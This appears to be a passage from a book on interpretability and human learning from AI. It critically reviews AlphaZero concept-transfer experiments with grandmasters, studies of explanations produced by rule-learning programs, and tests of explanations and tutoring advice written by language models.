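Researchers on a similar project in chess had no microscope slides to show experts. AlphaZero is a program from Google DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure then explores how the game might continue. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that researchers could find many human ideas in the network's internal numbers, though the network was never trained on human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked instead for ideas that human players lack.

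For each chess position, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers *z*, called activations. One of the layers Schut and colleagues studied has 16,384. They represent a concept as a direction, which is a list of weights *v*, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score, *v*·*z*, for how strongly the concept is present in the position.

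To find such directions, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a worse line that it had considered and rejected. They then solved

minimise |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … such that *v*·*z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*ₜ⁻ for every step *t*

Here *z*ₜ⁺ stands for the activations after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *z*ₜ⁻ for those after *t* moves of the rejected one. The concept must score at least as high in the preferred line at every step. Keeping the total of the weights small makes most of them zero, so that the concept depends on few activations. (Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the condition as well, so the calculation has to exclude that answer.)

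Suppose there were only two activations. They are (3, 1) and then (4, 1) in the preferred line, and (2, 1) and then (2, 2) in the rejected line. The weights (1, 0) give scores of 3 and 4 for the preferred line and 2 and 2 for the rejected one, so the concept is whatever the first activation measures. We can't tell from the calculation what that is in chess terms.

The method produced a large number of directions, many of them familiar or useful in only one position. Schut and colleagues began with positions where AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version of it preferred different moves, so that they would find ideas AlphaZero had learned late. They then kept only the concepts that passed two tests.

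In one test, the researchers checked whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. The same student improved much less when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

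The other test was for novelty. The researchers collected activations from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games and the same number in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild its direction more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from the grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original ones. A concept could pass this test even if grandmasters know it, because they may rarely get the chance to play it.

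### Four grandmasters

The students in the final experiment were four of the world's best chess players. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a chess blogger's post on Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same ones.

The players first chose a move in four positions for each concept. Next, they saw the same positions with the moves AlphaZero would play and some of the alternatives it had considered. Finally, they chose moves in new positions that involved the same concepts, without any help. Schut and colleagues did not describe the concepts or tell the players which positions belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

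| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 positions per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 positions imply a standard error of at least 0.32 by the usual formula. The gain would still be unlikely to be pure chance, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the published figure suggests.

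One of the more successful concepts shows what the players had to learn. In one position, the grandmaster chose the natural move, bringing White's bishop to a good square in the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward to attack a black piece. Black drives it away by advancing a pawn, which leaves Black's king slightly exposed, and the bishop retreats to the square the grandmaster had picked. Several moves later, the exposed king allows White to give up the queen for two lesser pieces and come out ahead. The grandmaster called the idea "clever". In another position with the same concept, AlphaZero moves the queen to prepare a pawn advance in front of White's own king, which players normally avoid. This grandmaster matched AlphaZero's move in none of the four positions at first, and in two of the four new ones afterwards.

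These two positions have nothing obvious in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept combines improving one's own pieces with exploiting the opponent's weaknesses, but they admit that this may not fully capture it. They also tried to relate it to known ideas using a graph of which concepts tend to occur together. The graph linked it to gaining space and recapturing pieces, but many chess plans fit that description.

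*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, also describes a failure with a concept that involved giving up a pawn for more space. A player found AlphaZero's move in one of the first positions but rejected its move in a later one because the opponent seemed able to keep the extra pawn.

### What the chess scores can and cannot show

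Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept because it had only four players. The lack of a control group is a more serious problem than the small sample. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a player might expect the next one to be surprising too and pass over the natural move. Schut and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the gain, though they think such strong players look for unusual moves anyway.

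The researchers could have checked this the way they checked the student network, by having some grandmasters study random positions from AlphaZero's games and then take the same test. If those grandmasters had improved as much as the others, the gain would have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style, not from learning particular concepts. The researchers probably left out this comparison because the world's best players have little time to spare.

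The Lichess blogger also suggests that the low scores at the start may reflect weaker calculation rather than a missing concept, because a strong player often considers a familiar idea but rejects it after missing a good move several steps later. This is plausible for the bishop move, since provoking a weakness is a standard idea and the surprise is the queen sacrifice that follows. But grandmasters are unlikely to have become much better at calculating by studying 12 or 16 positions, so something else must have raised their scores, perhaps the concepts, the expectation of surprise, or luck with easier positions.

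The scoring may also have understated what the players learned. According to the 2023 version of the paper, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final positions but then chose another. They had noticed the idea but didn't trust it enough to play it, much as many kitchen players at first ignored a correct tip. The scoring could also overstate learning, since a player who guessed AlphaZero's move for a bad reason got full marks. The researchers withheld the players' individual answers to protect their privacy, so nobody outside the team can check how often either happened.

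### Does learning by example count as comprehension?

For one feature, TAF, the pathologists meet both requirements for comprehension, explaining and predicting. They can describe it as "tumour cells next to fat", and people who had studied the examples recognised it in about nine patches out of ten. They still do not understand the whole network, because TAF is one of 200 clusters, and all 200 together leave at least a fifth of the variation in the network's scores unexplained.

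The grandmasters became better at predicting AlphaZero's moves, but they could not say what they had learned, and neither could the researchers. The published comments explain single moves well, for instance how a queen move stops a knight and protects a pawn, but none states what the positions for a given concept have in common.

A grandmaster who finds better moves has learned something useful whether or not she can describe it, as Ben had in the invented hospital. But it seems better to call this skill and to keep the word "comprehension" for something that other people can examine. Experts often know more than they can put into words. The doctors who wrote MYCIN's rules could not always justify them, and chess coaches have long taught by giving students sets of puzzles on a theme.

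Once TAF had a name and a description, pathologists who had never worked with the network could compare it with a feature of their own, find that a third of the examples did not fit, and argue that contact matters rather than closeness. A grandmaster who disagrees with AlphaZero can argue only about one position at a time. This limitation does less harm in chess, where a player can check a move with a computer within seconds. A pathologist who has picked up a vague sense that a tumour looks dangerous may wait five years to find out whether she was right, and by then she may have recommended chemotherapy for hundreds of people.

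Naming a pattern can also mislead, because the name may describe something more uniform than the pattern itself. All 25 of the most typical TAF patches showed tumour touching fat, but only 16 of the 25 random ones did. Somebody who had studied only the typical patches would have learned SARIFA and believed it was the network's feature. SARIFA may be the better feature here, but in another case the learner might misjudge a third of the model's examples without realising it. An analyst who teaches by example should therefore include random members of the cluster, as Wulczyn and colleagues did, along with cases that look similar but fall outside it. A separate field called machine teaching studies how best to choose such examples.

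The amount of teaching also differed greatly. The people who learned TAF from patches saw 50 labelled examples and practised on 50 more with the answers. Each grandmaster saw four positions per concept and wasn't told which positions shared a concept. Chess positions take far longer to study than patches, but labelling them would have taken no extra effort. With labels, the researchers could also have shown the players a mixed set of new positions and asked which involved a given concept, like the test people took for TAF. In chess, such a test would have separated recognising a concept from calculating the right move, and answered much of the blogger's doubt.

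## Explanations written by language models: do people learn from them

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's positions got no description of the concepts behind the positions, because nobody had one. An analyst could ask a language model to describe a predictive model's rules, or an expert's habits, in plain words. Researchers have begun to test whether people learn from these descriptions.

The standard they use dates from 1988, when Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, graded machine learning on a three-level scale. In weak learning, a program predicts better as it gets more data. In strong learning, it also states what it has learned in symbols, such as if-then rules. In ultra-strong learning, it teaches people, who then do better than people who studied the same data on their own. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues later turned this scale into an experiment in *Ultra-Strong Machine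 Learning* (2018). GUIDON was designed in the 1970s to teach with MYCIN's rules, but Clancey's accounts of it contain no such comparison.

The usual measure today is the explanatory effect:

explanatory effect = mean score after studying with the machine's explanation − mean score after self-study

Both groups answer new questions without the explanation in front of them, so this is an unaided test with a comparison group. Suppose, with invented scores, that both groups start at 40% and the self-study group reaches 60%. If the explanation group reaches 70%, the effect is +10 points. If it reaches only 50%, the effect is −10 points, because people learned less with the explanation than through self-study. An analyst who tested only the explanation group would see a rise from 40% to 50% and conclude that the explanation helped.

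### Rules that helped and rules that harmed

Muggleton and colleagues used inductive logic programming, which learns if-then rules from examples and writes them as short logic programs. They gave 43 students an invented chemistry whose hidden rule had the same form as "grandparent", a link from one thing to another through a third. They asked 22 of the students to work out the rule from examples. Only 13 tried to write it down, and one got it right. The other 21 in this group averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases, and 5.24 after seeing the rule the system had learned. The students who saw the rule without first trying to find it averaged 4.33.

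Muggleton and colleagues call this the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning. The demonstration is modest because the students already knew the programming language and could get the answers by applying the rule line by line. In a related experiment with 78 students, the program stayed on the page with the first question, and the researchers do not report taking the rule away in the chemistry test. Students in the related experiment who recognised that an unlabelled program meant "ancestor" averaged 5.75 out of 7, while those who gave it a wrong name averaged 3.08. This suggests that names matter, though a student who understands a program well will also find it easier to name.

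*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) found that learned rules can also make people perform worse. The researchers disguised noughts and crosses as a game about islands. A program learned rules for winning it in one, two or three moves. The two-move rule is to take a territory that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. This wins because the opponent can block only one pair. The three-move rule is to make one pair, let the opponent block it, and then reach the two-pair position.

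All players saw the right answers to nine practice questions, and half also saw the program's reasons, in words and pictures. The main comparison covered 58 online workers with middling initial scores, 29 in each group. Players who had seen the reasons did better on two-move wins than those who had seen only the answers (p = 0.028). They did no better on one-move wins, and their scores on three-move wins fell after they read the explanations (p = 0.005).

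Ai and colleagues explain this with what they call a cognitive window. An explanation has to meet two conditions to help, and the first is that the rule must be short enough to learn. They model a learner as someone searching through all the rules of a given length, of which there are

*m*^*n* × *p*^((1+*j*)*n*)

where *n* is the number of clauses in the rule, *m* the number of templates for a clause, *p* the number of basic ideas it can use, and *j* the most conditions a clause can have. In the island game *m* is 4, *p* is 2 and *j* is 2, so each extra clause multiplies the possibilities by 32. Two clauses allow 1,024 rules, and four allow about a million. The three-move rule has seven clauses, which allow about 34 billion. Judging by the players' own descriptions of their strategies, online workers could manage about two clauses and university students about four.

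The second condition is that applying the rule must take less mental work than solving the problem directly. The researchers estimate this work by counting the symbols a computer handles when it runs the rule. The one-move rule saves no mental work, because a player who follows it still has to look for the winning territory.

This account is plausible and fits the kitchen players who could not use several tips at once, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers took the limits of two and four clauses from the same round of experiments that they are supposed to explain. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had shown no consistent effect, perhaps because adults already play it well. The online workers who improved on two-move wins could also hardly say why. Only two of the 37 descriptions from players who had seen the reasons were of high quality, compared with one of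 33 from players who had studied alone. However, the researchers asked mostly about moves that players had got wrong or hesitated over.

### Language models explain how to find a fault

People wrote the templates that turned the island game's rules into sentences, a task that takes an expert's time for every new subject. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers gave this task to language models and tested the results on people.

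The task was to find the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. A person connects extra power to a cable and watches the bulb. If it lights up, the fault lies before that cable, and otherwise it lies elsewhere. The best first test divides the suspects as evenly as possible. If *q* is the share of suspects in the smaller group, the test yields

*H*(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

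bits of information. With eight suspects, a test that splits them four and four yields 1 bit, and one that splits them one and seven yields 0.54. The researchers scored each choice this way, and adjusted the scale so that the best available test always earned 1 point.

A program learned this strategy as a set of logic rules. Two language models trained on computer code described the rules in plain English, and a third model combined their descriptions into one explanation. Three models then scored the explanations. The researchers read the top-scoring quarter and picked one for each of three lessons: how to find the gates that power only one bulb, how to divide the suspects, and how to choose the test.

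The study recruited 150 people online and kept 144. In the lessons, 40 people studied alone, 62 read the machine-written explanations, and 42 read short ones by experts. Everyone saw the right answers, and the two groups with explanations saw extra highlighting on the diagrams. Everyone then chose the first test in 15 new problems where halving the possibilities works: five about circuits, five about a blockage in water pipes, and five about finding a number in an ordered list.

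Neither kind of explanation made a significant difference on circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). The study found no evidence that the machine-written explanations taught people the strategy, though with groups of this size it would often have missed an effect smaller than about half a standard deviation.

The short expert explanations seemed to help some people. Ai and colleagues split the participants by their score on the first problem. Among the 56 high scorers, those who read the experts' text did about one standard deviation better on circuits than those who studied alone (p = 0.046). They also did better than those who read the machine's text (p = 0.038). The machine's text was no better than self-study (p = 0.75).

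The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, and it needs some caution. Participants seem to have done the first problem after the lessons, so the explanations could already have affected who counted as a high scorer. Dividing 144 people in enough ways will also produce some group in which a treatment appears to work. On lists, the experts' text helped only high scorers who had spent longer reading, while on pipes it helped high scorers who had read quickly, and only on difficult problems.

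### Why the machine's text may have failed

In the lesson on choosing a test, the experts told the reader in three sentences (38 words) to compare the two groups for every test and pick the test whose smaller group is largest. The language model used more than 300 words. It introduced a "Circuit Divider", a "Group Size Calculator" and an "Optimal Test Finder", because the researchers had asked it to invent a name for each part of the program. Readers had to learn these names before reaching the one idea that mattered. Ai and colleagues attribute the failure to this length and complexity, which is consistent with the cognitive window.

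The machine's text on dividing the suspects also seems to contain a mistake. The experts group together the gates whose outgoing cables all lead to the test point, while the machine's text groups together the gates that get all their power from it. Both methods give the same division in a single chain of gates, but they can differ in a branching circuit. Suppose gates 1 and 2 both feed gate 3, which needs power from both to light the bulb, and somebody connects power to the cable between gates 1 and 3. If the bulb lights up, gate 1 is faulty and the other two work. But a reader who followed the machine's text would still suspect gate 3, because it also depends on gate 2. The researchers had chosen this text because they thought it described the learned strategy correctly. If the mistake did confuse people, a shorter version containing it would have confused them too.

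The models that judged the explanations were a poor guide to what people would learn from them. They rated these explanations above ones a single model wrote unaided and, for the island game and a sorting task, above the templates that had taught people in earlier studies. For the circuits, they used the experts' texts as reference answers and apparently did not score them. The judges were told to consider depth, creativity and level of detail, which tends to favour long texts. One explanation that was wrong about branching circuits got 8, 6 and 9 out of 10. Asking readers for their opinion would not have solved the problem, because people can also be satisfied with an explanation that teaches them nothing about the model it explains, as the bar exam experiment showed.

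A language model can also take the test instead of marking the text. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, gave 14 models the materials from five earlier experiments and checked whether they ranked the explanations as people had. One of those experiments, by Warren and colleagues, taught people to predict blood alcohol levels. Participants' accuracy afterwards was 63.6% with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal ones and 59.0% in a control group, so the largest gain over the control group was 4.6 points. The models' rankings generally tended in the same direction as people's, but Kenny and colleagues want such tests to supplement experiments on people, not replace them. That seems wise, because a language model can easily keep track of 300 words, so its results may not reveal the problem that people had with the circuit lessons.

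People may also need more help to apply a strategy to a new subject. Apart from a passing mention of binary search, the machine's texts dealt only with circuits. *Transferable XAI* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2026) explained directly how two models are related, for example by showing which factors matter more for predicting diabetes than for predicting heart disease. Participants who saw this comparison understood the second model better than those who got a separate explanation of each model, though the comparison took more mental effort. Language models did not write these explanations, but they could probably write similar ones.

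### Language models describe what expert teachers do

Research on tutoring gives a more favourable result. Experts often cannot explain how they do their work, as Clancey found with the doctors who contributed to MYCIN. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model could work out experts' methods by reading what they write.

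The study used conversations in which a child in the first five years of school makes a mistake in mathematics. Each came with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. Other researchers had already interviewed four expert teachers and condensed their method into three steps: decide what type of error it is, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind the strategy. The last two steps each have about ten options.

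Cho and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o 320 of these conversations and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. It produced eight steps, including acknowledging the child's effort at the start, asking questions that lead the child to the error, and ending with encouragement. They also had it produce one version without any conversations and another limited to three steps.

They then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics. Each saw three example replies by experts, reviewed one set of steps or none, and wrote replies to five new mistakes. GPT-4o marked every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table shows how far the novices' average mark fell below the experts' on the same mistakes.

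| Guidance | Novices | Gap to experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| Model's steps, written without conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| Model's three steps, from conversations | 94 | 0.46 |
| Experts' three steps, from interviews | 87 | 0.43 |
| Model's eight steps, from conversations | 91 | −0.09 |

The eight steps did significantly better than every other kind of guidance, and scored 0.52 points higher than the experts' own steps. That gap is the average of the gaps for usefulness and caring, and about four-fifths of it came from caring, where the difference was 0.82 points. There was no significant difference in usefulness (p = 0.65), which covers whether a reply helps the child find and understand the mistake. About 60% of the replies in the eight-step group opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try".

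GPT-4o had both written the steps and marked the replies, so it may have rewarded the kind of reply it had recommended. Cho and colleagues checked for this with a model from another company, which gave similar results, and with eight experienced tutors, who rated a sample of 40 replies. The tutors' rankings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's, more closely on caring (a correlation of 0.79) than on usefulness (0.54). No child read any of the replies, so nobody knows whether the children would have learned more from them.

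It is also doubtful that the novices gained expert knowledge that was hard to put into words. In a separate test, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself. When it was given advice for tutors in any subject, taken from two college websites, its replies scored about as well overall as those based on the eight steps. They were less useful but at least as caring. The novices' advantage was mainly in caring, so a page of ordinary tutoring tips might have helped them just as much, but Cho and colleagues did not test this.

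The comparison with the experts' own steps is also a little unfair, because a novice has to know when to choose "Provide a hint" from a long menu, while anyone can immediately follow "Begin by acknowledging the student's effort." When GPT-4o's advice was limited to three steps, it did no better than the experts'.

### Why the two studies came out differently

In the circuit study, a program had already produced an exact statement of the best strategy, so an expert who understood it could write it down in three sentences, and a language model could only make that longer or introduce mistakes. The teachers had no such statement and had to describe their own habits in interviews, while GPT-4o could compare hundreds of their replies with those of novices. A language model seems more likely to be useful where experts have left plenty of examples of their work but no good account of how they do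 it.

The tasks also differed. A tutor can raise a reply's mark by adding a friendly opening, which takes no calculation. To choose a good test, a person has to trace the cables and count the gates on each side for several possible tests. A long explanation gets in the way of that work, whereas a tutor can ignore most of a list of eight steps and still benefit from one.

The two studies also measured success differently. The circuit score measured how much information a choice would yield, which does not depend on anyone's taste. The tutoring score was a language model's judgment of a piece of writing. Such judgments had failed to predict learning in the circuit study, but there the models were judging explanations. In the tutoring study they judged what people wrote after reading the explanations, which is closer to measuring performance.

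The circuit study is also the better test of learning, because people had to solve new problems, some in other subjects, after the lessons ended. Cho and colleagues do not say whether the steps stayed on the screen while the novices wrote. If they did, the novices may have followed them as a checklist without learning them. Either way, the novices replied within minutes of reading the steps. Testing for learning would mean bringing the same people back a week later and asking them to reply to new mistakes without the steps.
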